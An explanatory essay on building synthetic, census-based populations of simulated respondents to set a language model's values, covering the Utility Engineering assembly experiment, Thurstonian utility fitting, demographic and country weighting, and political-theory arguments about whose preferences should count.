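# Demographic weighting and sampling frames for synthetic populations that set a language model's values

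## How can a simulated population set a language model's values?

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its developers first train it on a huge body of writing, then usually train it further on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The people who compare the answers therefore have some influence on what the finished model favors. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) says that they are often a convenience sample, with some demographic groups over-represented and others under-represented.

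Some researchers have tried to replace the human judges with a language model. They assemble short personal profiles, prompt the model to answer as each person would, and count the answers. They then train a second model until its choices match the counts. A model that answers from a profile is a *simulated respondent*, and a set of profiles that represents a real population is a *synthetic population*. In this work, "values" means only the order in which a model ranks possible states of the world, inferred from its choices between pairs.

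In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a simulated population to change the values of a small open model. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and two universities, had first measured the preferences of 23 models over 500 outcomes, and some of the results alarmed them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The models had similar preferences on US policy, in line with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. The team argued that models acquire such rankings whether or not anybody chooses them, so leaving them alone is also risky. To get a better ranking, they simulated a citizen assembly, a body of ordinary people selected by lot to resemble the population, who work through a contested question together.

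### From choices to utilities

The data come from forced choices, in which the model reads two sentences, each describing a state of the world, and must reply with only "A" or "B". The states include the gift of a kayak, a national carbon tax, an asteroid strike, and Japanese citizenship for a selection of AIs. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favor a letter. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. The team interpreted the repeated "A" as indifference, and averaging over the two orders counts it as an even split between the money and the car.

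Counting the answers gives a proportion. For a single model this is the fraction of repeated queries in which it picks the first outcome. For a population it is the *vote share*, the fraction of respondents who prefer one outcome to the other. Vote shares belong to pairs, however, and 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. To get one number per outcome the team fitted a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who developed this way of scaling judgments in the 1920s. The model treats the worth of an outcome $x$ as a random quantity with a normal distribution, whose mean is $\mu_x$ and whose variance is $\sigma_x^2$. If the worths of $x$ and $y$ vary independently, the chance that $x$ comes out ahead is

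$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its value is 0.5 when the two means are equal and approaches 1 as the mean of $x$ rises further above the other. A fitting program searches for the means and variances that bring the predicted shares closest to the observed ones, and the fitted means are the utilities. When the shares come from a population and a developer trains a model to match them, the resulting ranking is the *target utility*.

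Suppose every variance is one half, which makes the square root equal to 1. Five respondents in six prefer $x$ to $y$, so the gap between their means is $\Phi^{-1}(5/6)$, about 0.97. Four in six prefer $y$ to $z$, a gap of about 0.43. The model then places $x$ above $z$ by 1.40 and predicts that 92 percent would prefer $x$ to $z$, although nobody has voted on that pair. It can therefore rank hundreds of outcomes from a fraction of the possible comparisons. The utilities measure how lopsided the votes are, not how strongly people feel. An outcome that nearly everyone slightly prefers to the status quo gets a higher utility than one that half the people desperately need and the other half would rather do without.

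A population's votes may not fit any ranking, even if every respondent's preferences are consistent. For example, if three groups of equal size rank the outcomes $x, y, z$; $y, z, x$; and $z, x, y$, then two thirds of respondents prefer $x$ to $y$, two thirds prefer $y$ to $z$, and two thirds prefer $z$ to $x$. The best Thurstonian fit gives all three outcomes the same mean and predicts an even vote on every pair, an error of 17 percentage points each time. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1 percent of triples for the largest models they tested, but that result is about individual models, so it doesn't rule out cycles in a population's votes.

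### The simulated assembly

To build the assembly, the team started with anonymous records of real people from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Each profile they drew gives a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, annual household income, marital status and state of residence. All seven characteristics come from one record, so they fit together as they do in a real person.

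The team assigned party separately from the record, drawing Democrat or Republican with equal probability. A profile's party therefore has no connection with its age, its state or anything else in it, and there are no independents. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) had already shown a way to avoid this. Its software for simulated discussion groups draws each profile from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, so a respondent's political views come with the demographics.

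Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, then receives the profile and an instruction to be that person, with matching biases, beliefs, accent and word choice. The instructions also differ by party. The model should "not assume far left ideologies" if the profile is a Democrat, and "not assume moderate ideologies" if it is a Republican. Mazeika and colleagues give no reason for this difference, and both it and the coin toss for party can change the target.

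Each question goes to a new group of six simulated respondents, and the vote share is the fraction of the six who choose the first outcome. The respondents do not hear one another's reasons. Since discussion is most of what a real assembly does, this "assembly" is more like an opinion poll.

The experiment used 373 outcomes, which make 69,378 possible pairs. The team asked the simulated respondents about 12,746 of those pairs, or about 18 percent, and collected six votes per pair, for a total of 76,476 votes. That would be a lot to ask of a human panel, which makes simulation appealing. The team used 10,196 of the pairs for training and 2,550 for testing.

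The model that the team then retrained was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller relative of the one that had cast the votes. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, adjusts a model so as to reduce a penalty called the loss. For a question on which a share $p$ of the respondents chose A, the loss was

$$-\,p\log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two letters. The loss is smallest when $P(A)$ equals $p$. If four respondents in six choose A, the training therefore pulls the model towards answering A two times in three, where a training label that recorded only the majority would pull it towards answering A always. A second term penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on a large set of ordinary instructions, to preserve the rest of its abilities. The Thurstonian formula plays no part in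 the training itself. The model learns the shares, and the target utility is the ranking that the shares imply.

The method has an oddity unrelated to demography. Many of the example outcomes in *Utility Engineering* begin with "You", such as "you" receiving a horse or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. "You" refers to a simulated respondent during the vote, perhaps an accountant in Ohio or a retired nurse in Texas, but to the model itself when the retrained model answers the same question. If such sentences were among the 373, the training taught a language model to rank its own prospects as an American would rank theirs, and it is far from obvious that this is desirable.

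### What the result measures

Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with the majority of the simulated assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 percent on test questions that were not in the training set. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can install a given set of preferences.

Neither figure includes human opinions. The census determined who the simulated respondents were, and Llama-3.3-70B supplied all their answers, so the 90.6 percent measures how closely one language model fits another model's simulation of Americans. There is reason to doubt that such simulations are accurate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that census-based Korean profiles missed national survey results by about 30 percentage points on average.

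Before training on the assembly's answers, the small model already agreed with it on nearly three questions in four, presumably because many pairs are easy. For example, people of any age or income would probably prefer a fall in global poverty to an asteroid strike. How much the profiles contributed to the remaining questions is unknown, because the paper doesn't report the obvious control of having Llama-3.3-70B answer with no profile and training the small model on those answers. Part of the gain could therefore come from the small model imitating a larger one.

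Six votes are also a noisy measure of what a population prefers. If 60 percent of a synthetic population would choose A, a random panel of six gives A a majority only 54 percent of the time, ties 28 percent of the time, and favors B the remaining 18 percent. No model could agree reliably with such panels, so agreement of 90.6 percent implies that most questions were not close. If a coin toss settles ties, the winning side must have had the support of at least about 76 percent of the synthetic population on average. This does not prove that the simulated respondents were too uniform, since real people would be just as united on some of these pairs, but the figure would be worth checking against a human sample.

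Mazeika and colleagues report two more effects. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they counted how often the model named the option to which it also assigned the highest utility. This fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. They call the behavior mostly preserved, which is fair, but the drop is nearly a fifth. They also report that political bias was "visibly reduced" on a map that compares the models' policy preferences with those of US politicians. The politicians on that map are also simulated, by Llama-3.3-70B. Any slant in how that model simulates Democrats and Republicans would affect both the assembly and the map, so the map cannot be used to detect it.

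The team presents the method as preliminary and hopes for better simulated assemblies. The follow-up papers of 2026 instead examined how preferences are measured. The measurement reproduced well in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeated it on seven newer models with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. The connection with behavior looks weaker, since the prospect of a preferred outcome did not reliably make the models work better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes stated preferences, which are a model's answers to a direct question, from revealed preferences, which show in what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured stated preferences. The paper cites a study by Yamin and colleagues (2026) that examined revealed preferences and found only moderate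 coherence.

A stated preference can also depend on the task around it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models pairwise questions, either on their own or within a task such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but rankings within the more subjective categories changed considerably, and exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of ten lives for one in a standalone question could therefore become about four for one, or twenty-five for one, within a task. Mazeika and colleagues had found little change when they tested GPT-4o and its smaller version with translations, typing errors, different option labels and long stretches of unrelated software logs. The two findings are compatible because a writing task has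 a bearing on the question, while an unrelated log does not. Trhlik and colleagues did not test a retrained model, but the assembly's questions were all standalone, so the 90.6 percent result has been shown only for that kind of question until somebody repeats the test within a realistic task.

A vote on whether global poverty should fall by 10 percent also gives no direct guidance on a fall of 5 or 20 percent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) examines such cases using the list of outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. It turns each of 146 outcomes into a ladder of seven versions, from weaker to stronger, and compares every pair on a ladder in both orders to see whether a model's choices follow the steps.

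### Constituency, frame, weights and answers

All these objections would apply to any target, including one from a perfect referendum. The population enters at a different point, through the vote shares. Divide it into *cells*, groups whose members share the same value on every weighting variable, such as women aged 30 to 39 in one region. Write $p_j$ for the vote share within cell $j$ and $w_j$ for the cell's *weight*, the number that fixes how much the cell counts in the total, and let the weights add up to 1. The vote share of the whole population is then

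$$p = \sum_j w_j\, p_j$$

In an invented example with two cells, 62 percent of adults under 45 prefer $x$ to $y$, as do 44 percent of older adults. If the younger cell has a weight of 0.45, the total is $0.45 \times 0.62 + 0.55 \times 0.44 = 0.521$, a narrow majority for $x$. If the sample contains too few young people and their weight is only 0.30, the total is 0.494 and the majority prefers $y$, although no respondent has changed an answer. In the Thurstonian model, again with a square root of 1, the utility gap between $x$ and $y$ falls from 0.05 to −0.02. This shift would hardly change a model that learns vote shares, but it would reverse the answer of a model that learns majorities.

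Mazeika and colleagues set no explicit weights. Every vote in their assembly counts for one sixth, so over many questions a cell counts in proportion to the chance that a randomly drawn profile belongs to it. Drawing the party by coin toss is therefore a weighting decision that gives each party half of the total weight.

The sum depends on four decisions. The first is whose preferences should count in setting the model's values. These people make up the *constituency*, and a person or group within it has *standing*. Someone has to settle the constituency before a survey begins, so no survey can discover it. The second decision is the *sampling frame*, the list or dataset that supplies the profiles. A cell missing from the frame has a weight of zero in practice, even if its members have standing. The profiles that vote are a sample drawn from the frame, and the sample may differ from the frame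 through bad luck or bad design. The third decision is the weights, which can correct for some of those differences. The fourth is who or what produces the $p_j$, which in a simulation means choosing a model and a prompt.

The experiment by Sana and colleagues is a useful comparison because it keeps these levels separate and uses real people's preferences. Their constituency is US adults, and their sampling frame is PRISM, a public dataset that links people's ratings of model answers to demographic facts about the raters. They drew a panel of 145 raters from PRISM by a lottery that had to match US proportions on seven attributes, to within a tenth of each proportion, and trained Llama models on only the panel's preferences. In a second version, they avoided discarding data by keeping all the raters and weighting each by the probability of being selected for such a panel. They proved that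 the two versions have the same training objective on average.

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Sana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Constituency | US population | US adults |
| Sampling frame | 2023 American Community Survey, plus a random party | PRISM raters from several countries |
| Sample | Six profiles per question | A panel of 145, or all raters |
| Weights | Equal for every vote | Equal on the panel, or by chance of selection |
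| Source of the answers | Llama-3.3-70B | The raters themselves |

The team judged the trained models against a 75-clause constitution, a list of principles for model behavior that a representative US panel had helped to write. The model trained on the panel of 145 raters came first under all six methods of combining the rankings, and the weighted version beat the one trained on the raw pool. Who supplies the preferences therefore makes a measurable difference to the model. But not all PRISM raters live in the United States, and the 145 came from several countries. A rater elsewhere with the right age, religion and job can fill an American quota, so the panel matches US proportions even though its sampling frame is not the US population.

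Simulation adds a further way to go wrong, and a little algebra separates it from the rest. Let $w_j$ and $p_j$ be the true weights and vote shares, and let hats mark the ones that a project actually uses. The error in the total is

$$\hat p - p = \sum_j (\hat w_j - w_j)\, p_j + \sum_j \hat w_j\, (\hat p_j - p_j)$$

Better weights can reduce the first sum to zero. The second sum contains the errors in the simulated answers, and it remains even when every weight is correct.

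## Whose preferences should count: one nation's, the users', or everyone's?

A statistician can estimate the preferences of Americans, a chatbot's users, or adults worldwide, but none of these estimates shows which group's preferences a model should follow.

Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) splits the design of any system that follows society's values into three decisions: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine the results (aggregation). A simulated assembly measures values by prompting the model and aggregates them using weights and fitted utilities, but the method does not determine whose values should count.

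Baum argues that designers who want to let the public decide whose preferences count can't do so, because somebody must first choose who gets to vote on the question. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. An AI system told to work out for itself whose values matter would have the same problem, because it would have to start from the opinions of some group that its designers had picked.

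An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. A city has a million adults, and 200,000 of them ride in driverless cars, which can either drive fast or save energy. Seventy percent of the riders favor the fast setting, as do 30 percent of the other adults. The cars' electricity comes from a power plant across the border, where a million neighbors breathe the smoke and only 20 percent favor the fast setting. In this example, the figures contain no error.

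| Constituency | Share preferring the fast setting | Utility gap in favor of fast |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | 70% | 0.52 |
| All adults in the city | 38% | −0.31 |
| City and neighbors, counted equally | 29% | −0.55 |
| City and neighbors, each rider counting 5 times | 41% | −0.23 |
| City and neighbors, each rider counting 20 times | 56% | 0.15 |

The last column uses the Thurstonian formula with a square root of 1. Everyone's answers stay the same from row to row, and a larger sample would not help anyone choose among the rows.

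### The boundary problem

Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1970 complaint that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it. A referendum on Northern Ireland's status, for example, could include the voters of Northern Ireland, of the whole United Kingdom, or of the Irish Republic as well. A unionist and a nationalist who are both committed to democracy can still disagree about which of these referendums would be democratic.

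One response is to let every people define itself, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) recounts Dahl's reply that, by this standard, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that the principle that those affected by a decision ought to make it leads to an infinite regress. Someone must first decide who is affected, and the people affected by that decision ought to make it too.

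Arrhenius thinks Whelan has confused two questions. Whether smoke harms a neighbor depends on the facts and on a theory of what is in people's interests, and neither is a matter for a vote. Similarly, utilitarians want to maximize well-being, but they don't define it by asking which definition would maximize it. This stops the regress but helps a model's designers less than it seems to, because somebody still has to choose the theory of interests, and people who disagree about the constituency will often disagree about that too.

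### Citizens of one state

The experiments by Mazeika and colleagues and by Sana and colleagues both took the US population as their constituency. This is convenient because a census bureau has already counted the people and published their characteristics.

Song argues on principle that the state should set the boundary of democratic membership. In her view, democracy requires political equality among its members as well as a procedure for counting votes. Equality takes enforceable rights and a real chance of influence, and states are the institutions that secure these. Democracy also depends on solidarity, because people who have to live with a joint decision must be willing to listen to one another and moderate their claims. A state also gives representatives a definite group of people to answer to. If membership depended on who was affected, the group would be enormous and would change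 from one decision to the next.

Much of this argument applies less well to language models than to parliaments. A representative who ignores the voters can lose the next election, but a company that trains a model on a simulated American public owes that public nothing afterwards. Solidarity is also irrelevant among simulated respondents who vote without hearing one another. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that a government buying a model for its own tax office or courts has a good reason to consult the people who live under its laws.

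Counting only one nation's preferences can exclude people abroad who bear the consequences. Arrhenius imagines the US government holding a referendum on where to conduct a nuclear test. The fallout will drift either over Nevada or into Mexico, and American voters choose Mexico by a large majority. If only the state's citizens are entitled to a say, this is an impeccable democratic decision, and even a better one than testing in Nevada. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* makes the same point about trade, security and climate, where people in one country can experience another country's democratic decision as tyranny.

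In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) accepts, up to a point, that AI could follow the principles of justice endorsed by the society around it. He gives three reasons for wanting more global principles. First, some societies broadly support oppressive practices, and governing a territory doesn't confer a right to use AI for them. Second, decent societies come into conflict because each finds its own morality obvious. Third, advanced AI may be hard to divide into national versions, much as the internet kept its basic protocols despite many governments' attempts to shape it.

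A defender of the national answer can reply that a developer could train a separate model for each country and add common limits. This would avoid imposing American values on Kenyans, for example, but a model that follows one nation's values can still help its users harm people elsewhere. A smaller problem is deciding who belongs to the nation. The American Community Survey samples residents of the United States, whether or not they are citizens, and leaves out Americans who live abroad. Song notes that the theories she opposes would draw roughly the same line, including long-term foreign residents and excluding many expatriates. A team that takes its profiles from this survey therefore takes a side in the dispute, perhaps unintentionally.

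### The users

A company might say that its model should reflect the people who use it. They chose the product, they deal with its faults every day, and the company already has a record of what they like. This is a good answer for many decisions, such as whether a chatbot uses bullet points or how bluntly it criticizes a user's poem, because people outside the conversation have little claim to a say in them.

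Counting only users' preferences leaves out other people whom a system affects. Baum cites an estimate that the way a self-driving car is programmed can change its energy use per mile by 13 percent, a large amount over a worldwide fleet. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, only their preferences count, although everyone else shares in the pollution. The same problem arises with a model that drafts political messages or screens job applicants, because it affects people who may never use it.

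Usage records also give more weight to people who use a system more. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a persistent minority taught it to be obscene. Baum calls the underlying rule "vote early and often". If 1 percent of users send 30 percent of the messages, a developer who samples messages gives those users 30 percent of the weight. Sampling accounts instead would correct this, but would still leave out people who have no account.

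The best reply on behalf of users is the narrower claim that they should decide what concerns only them, while others have a say in the rest. This is sensible, but it concedes that users alone should not set a model's values in general. We defer to users about bullet points because nobody else has a stake in them, so other people's preferences should count whenever they do have a stake.

### Everyone affected, in proportion to their stakes

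Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, state the general idea that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Arrhenius illustrates this with the schools of Waco, Texas. Icelanders should have no say in the schools' curriculum, but they should have a say in the teachers' use of hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer.

The principle is harder to limit than this example suggests. Who is affected depends on the decision, which depends on who takes part and which options they consider. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading, but argues that it leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries, which was its purpose. The article adds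 that if the right to participate is based on interests, it is far from obvious that everyone should have an equal say.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it, meaning how much the available options differ in their effect on that person's interests. People with no stake get no power, so there is no separate question of whom to include. Equal votes are a special case, suitable for general elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. The principle also supports individual rights. For example, what someone believes is almost entirely that person's concern, so letting a majority decide it would violate proportionality.

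They back the proposal with a theorem. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well outcome $x$ serves the interests of person $i$, and let $f$ be an increasing function that flattens out as interests rise, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. On the choice between $x$ and $y$, give person $i$ the weight

$$w_i(x,y) = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

If everyone votes for the outcome that serves them better, the supporters of $x$ outweigh the supporters of $y$ exactly when $\sum_i f(I_i(x))$ is larger than $\sum_i f(I_i(y))$. This is because the difference between the two sides' total weights equals the difference between the two sums. Since each outcome has a single sum, the pairwise votes must produce a consistent ranking.

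This can remove the three-group voting cycle described earlier. Suppose the groups' interests are as follows, and take $f(I) = I$ for simplicity.

| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Group 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Sum | 18 | 17 | 12 |

With equal votes, $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$, each by two groups to one. When votes are weighted by stake, $x$ beats $y$ by 3 to 2 and $y$ beats $z$ by 10 to 5. Two groups still prefer $z$ to $x$, but their combined stake is 4, while the third group would lose badly under $z$ and has a stake of 10, so $x$ wins that vote too.

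Whelan and Dahl both objected that such a principle would require a different electorate for every decision. This is a serious problem for real elections but a minor one for a simulation, because a program can recompute the weights for each of 12,746 pairs with very little computation. Synthetic populations may be the first setting where anyone could apply the principle literally.

Determining the stakes is the hard part. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote when the stakes are known, because a stake measures how much someone has to gain or lose, not which side they favor. Residents of a town next to a proposed power plant have a lot at stake but may disagree about whether they want it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also don't accept strong feelings as proof of a large stake, and they define interests in terms of human flourishing rather than money. This prevents people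 from gaining influence by exaggerating or being rich, but it requires a theory of flourishing before anyone can compute the weights. In the car example, the majority changes when a rider counts about 11.5 times as much as anyone else, and I know of no survey question that could establish whether the right number is 5 or 20.

The theorem also assumes that people vote for their own interests. A simulated respondent told to answer as a particular nurse would may vote for what the nurse thinks is right for other people, and the weighted total would then no longer have a clear meaning.

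### All living people, equally

Counting every living person equally avoids having to measure stakes. It expresses the belief that everyone's life matters equally. It also gives Whelan's regress a natural end because, as Arrhenius points out, nobody is left to admit once everyone is included. And it suits a technology that companies sell almost everywhere.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a design of this kind that anticipates the simulated assembly. A future AI system would learn a model of every human being, show each modeled person a possible future, and record a rating between 0 and 1. The value of that future to the system is an average over the set $D$ of all humans:

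$$U = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d$$

No rating can exceed 1, which limits how much influence anyone can gain by claiming to care more than others do. Hibbard compares this limit to "one person, one vote". Like Brighouse and Fleurbaey, he also considers a curved function that gives priority to the least satisfied, so a system can weight people equally and still take inequality into account.

Hibbard then replaces $1/|D|$ with a personal weight $c(d)$, which a private owner might set in proportion to shares in the company. In the extreme case, one person has a weight of 1 and the system serves that person alone. Hibbard predicts that unequal weights will create extreme inequality. He doesn't derive this from the formula, but a simple voting example illustrates his concern. If one shareholder in a company of 1,000 holds 60 percent of the shares and votes go by shares, that person decides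 every pairwise choice. A powerful system that acted on those choices could then make that person even richer.

Hibbard's warning counts less against weighting people by their stake in each question than against the weight $c(d)$, which stays the same for a person on every question. Someone with a large stake in the location of a power plant may have none in the language of the local schools. Weighting by stake can still create lasting privilege if the people who measure the stakes repeatedly assign the largest ones to their friends.

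The strongest reason to hesitate over following a worldwide majority is that large parts of humanity may have base or evil preferences, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised. Excluding the worst people would not be simple because, as Baum observes, somebody would have to define them, and past societies' definitions of madness and deviance give little reason to trust such judgments. A world majority could also outvote a small people on matters that concern only that people. A developer must also decide whether to weight countries by population or in some other way, and must find someone to answer on behalf of children, future people and animals if their preferences count too.

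Gabriel offers a way to treat people equally without letting the majority decide everything. He doubts that anyone will find a moral theory everyone accepts, so he looks for principles that people with different beliefs could regard as fair. Human rights are one candidate, because religious and secular traditions both endorse them, though for different reasons. Protections against violence have the widest support but leave most questions open, while rights to food or health care would give more guidance but have less support.

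Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", that is, if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, open to human control. He thinks they might also oppose large gaps between people who gain from it and people who lose. His remaining option is voting, which he concedes brings back the questions of who votes and how to count the votes.

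These ideas combine fairly well. For a general-purpose model used worldwide, giving all living people equal standing is easier to defend than counting only one nation or only paying customers. Rights can limit what the resulting majority may demand, and users can decide what concerns only them. Large and obvious stakes could justify departures from equality, as with the town beside the power plant. None of this follows from any survey, and someone who places more value on national self-government could reasonably reject it.

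### Collective Constitutional AI

The 75-clause constitution that Sana and colleagues used as a yardstick came from a real attempt to consult one nation. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults which principles an AI system should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

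A survey company recruited the participants to match American adults on age, gender, income and geography. The organizers screened out people unfamiliar with AI. The rest used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed hateful, irrelevant or duplicate statements.

Polis divided the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organizers favored statements with high agreement in both. The scoring method roughly multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group contains 80 percent of the participants. A statement with 90 percent agreement there and 30 percent in the smaller group scores 0.27, while a statement with 60 percent agreement in each scores 0.36. The second statement ranks higher, although only 60 percent of all participants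 agree with it, compared with 78 percent for the first. Everyone in the sample counted, but a member of the smaller group had more influence over the result than a member of the larger one.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, which drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behavior, while Anthropic's more often described behavior to avoid. The team trained one model on each constitution. Both performed about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human raters found them similarly helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

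The screening is the most questionable step. It probably produced better statements, but people who have never used a chatbot can still lose their jobs to one. By requiring familiarity with AI, the organizers shifted the constituency partway from citizens to users. The exercise also complicates a result from Sana and colleagues, whose model trained on a panel with American proportions did best when measured against a constitution written by Americans. That result is evidence that the selection worked, but not that Americans were the right people to ask.

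### Who guards the choice of constituency?

A developer that can choose among several defensible constituencies can also choose the one that gives the answer it wants. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values to produce a result the manipulator prefers. Designers can count only their allies' values, ask loaded questions, or divide people into groups the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts. They may also pick an ethically defensible rule for a bad reason, which is very hard for outsiders to detect.

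People can also tamper with the population after the rules are fixed. In one of Baum's examples, someone who wants an AI system to adopt a certain ethical view kills everyone who holds a different one. A system that follows all living people would then adopt the killer's view without breaking its own rule. Counting all living people equally also preserves the effects of past violence. Indigenous peoples would be a much larger share of the world's population if colonizers had not killed so many of them, and Baum notes that they tend to place more value on nature and future generations. If AI systems ever gain standing themselves, someone might be able to manipulate the count just by copying the software.

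Baum's main safeguard is an ethical standard independent of the vote it is used to judge. He suggests asking whether existing democratic decisions permit a manipulation, whether it improves the rules on standing, measurement or aggregation, and whether an independent moral theory supports it. Such a standard can distinguish the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed the electorate for the better, from voter suppression. It also gives grounds to condemn the murders in his example, which the rule of counting the living does not.

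He also wants governments, journalists, civil society and other institutions to enforce the standard, and he recommends watching new systems closely so that the rules can keep up with the technology. A developer could instead drop social choice for another ethical framework, such as maximizing experienced well-being. Or it could use a hybrid, in which people's preferences decide only where following them would not greatly reduce well-being. The hybrid looks the most practical, and its limit on preferences resembles the limits that rights would set in Gabriel's approach. But someone must write the overriding standard, so the danger of manipulation shifts to that step. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly argue that aggregation in general relocates moral commitments, often opaquely, and cannot replace them.

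Simulation makes this danger worse in one respect, because trying another constituency takes very little effort. A car company could compute all five rows of the table above in an afternoon and announce only the first. With almost as little effort, the company could prevent this by naming its constituency and its reasons before it sees any votes, then publishing the results for the alternatives it rejected.

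## How much should each country count in a worldwide population?

A developer who gives everyone in the world standing still has to combine the countries, because surveys and censuses cover one country at a time. The worldwide vote share is the same weighted sum as before, with a vote share $p_c$ and a weight $W_c$ for each country $c$ instead of each cell:

$$p = \sum_c W_c\, p_c$$

A census gives the size of each cell within a country and the country's total population, but it can't determine whether $W_c$ should be proportional to that total. That depends on whether a worldwide population is a collection of people or of countries.

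### By head, by country, or in between

Counting all living people equally seems to require weighting by head, which makes each country's weight $W_c$ proportional to its population. But a few very large countries can then outvote everyone else.

Giving each country equal weight follows the UN General Assembly, where India and Tuvalu have one vote each. Supporters see nations as parties in their own right, with their own laws, languages and ways of life, and think a small nation shouldn't lose every vote just because it is small.

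Intermediate rules give larger countries more weight, but not in proportion to their populations. One common version weights each country by the square root of its population, so a country with 100 times as many people gets 10 times the weight. The following invented example compares the three schemes.

| Population | Share preferring $x$ to $y$ | Weight by head | Weight by square root | Equal weight |
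|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.40 | 79.4% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| 25 million | 0.60 | 19.8% | 31.25% | 33.3% |
| 1 million | 0.80 | 0.8% | 6.25% | 33.3% |
| **Worldwide vote share for $x$** | | **0.443** | **0.488** | **0.600** |

The first two schemes favor $y$ and the third favors $x$. In the Thurstonian model, with the square root in the denominator equal to 1, the utility gap between $x$ and $y$ is −0.14, −0.03 and 0.25 under the three schemes respectively. All three weight each country in proportion to its population raised to a power $\alpha$, which is 1 for weighting by head, 0.5 for the square root and 0 for equal countries. In this example the majority switches from $x$ to $y$ as $\alpha$ rises past about 0.42, so a developer who wanted $x$ to win could choose a power of 0.4 and present it as a compromise.

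The schemes differ much more for real populations. UN projections for 2026 put India at about 1.48 billion people and China at about 1.41 billion, out of 8.30 billion worldwide. Weighting by population gives the two countries 35 percent of the total weight. Counting each of the 193 UN member states equally gives them 1 percent, and weighting by the square root of population gives them roughly 9 percent. Under equal country weights, a resident of Tuvalu counts over 150,000 times as much as a resident of India, and the 97 least populous member states would hold a majority of the weight with less than 4 percent of the world's people.

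### Do the reasons for intermediate rules carry over?

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published the argument for the square root in 1946. It concerns an assembly in which each country sends a delegate who votes as the majority at home wishes. One citizen matters only if the other votes at home are tied. If the other citizens vote as if by tossing coins, the chance of a tie among $N$ voters is about

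$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

This is about 0.0008 in a country of a million voters and 0.00008 in a country of 100 million. A citizen of the larger country is a tenth as likely to sway the delegate, so the larger country's delegate needs ten times the power to make the two citizens equally influential. A delegate's power can also differ from its share of the votes. In the example above, the largest country's delegate would have 10 of the 16 votes in such an assembly and would win every time.

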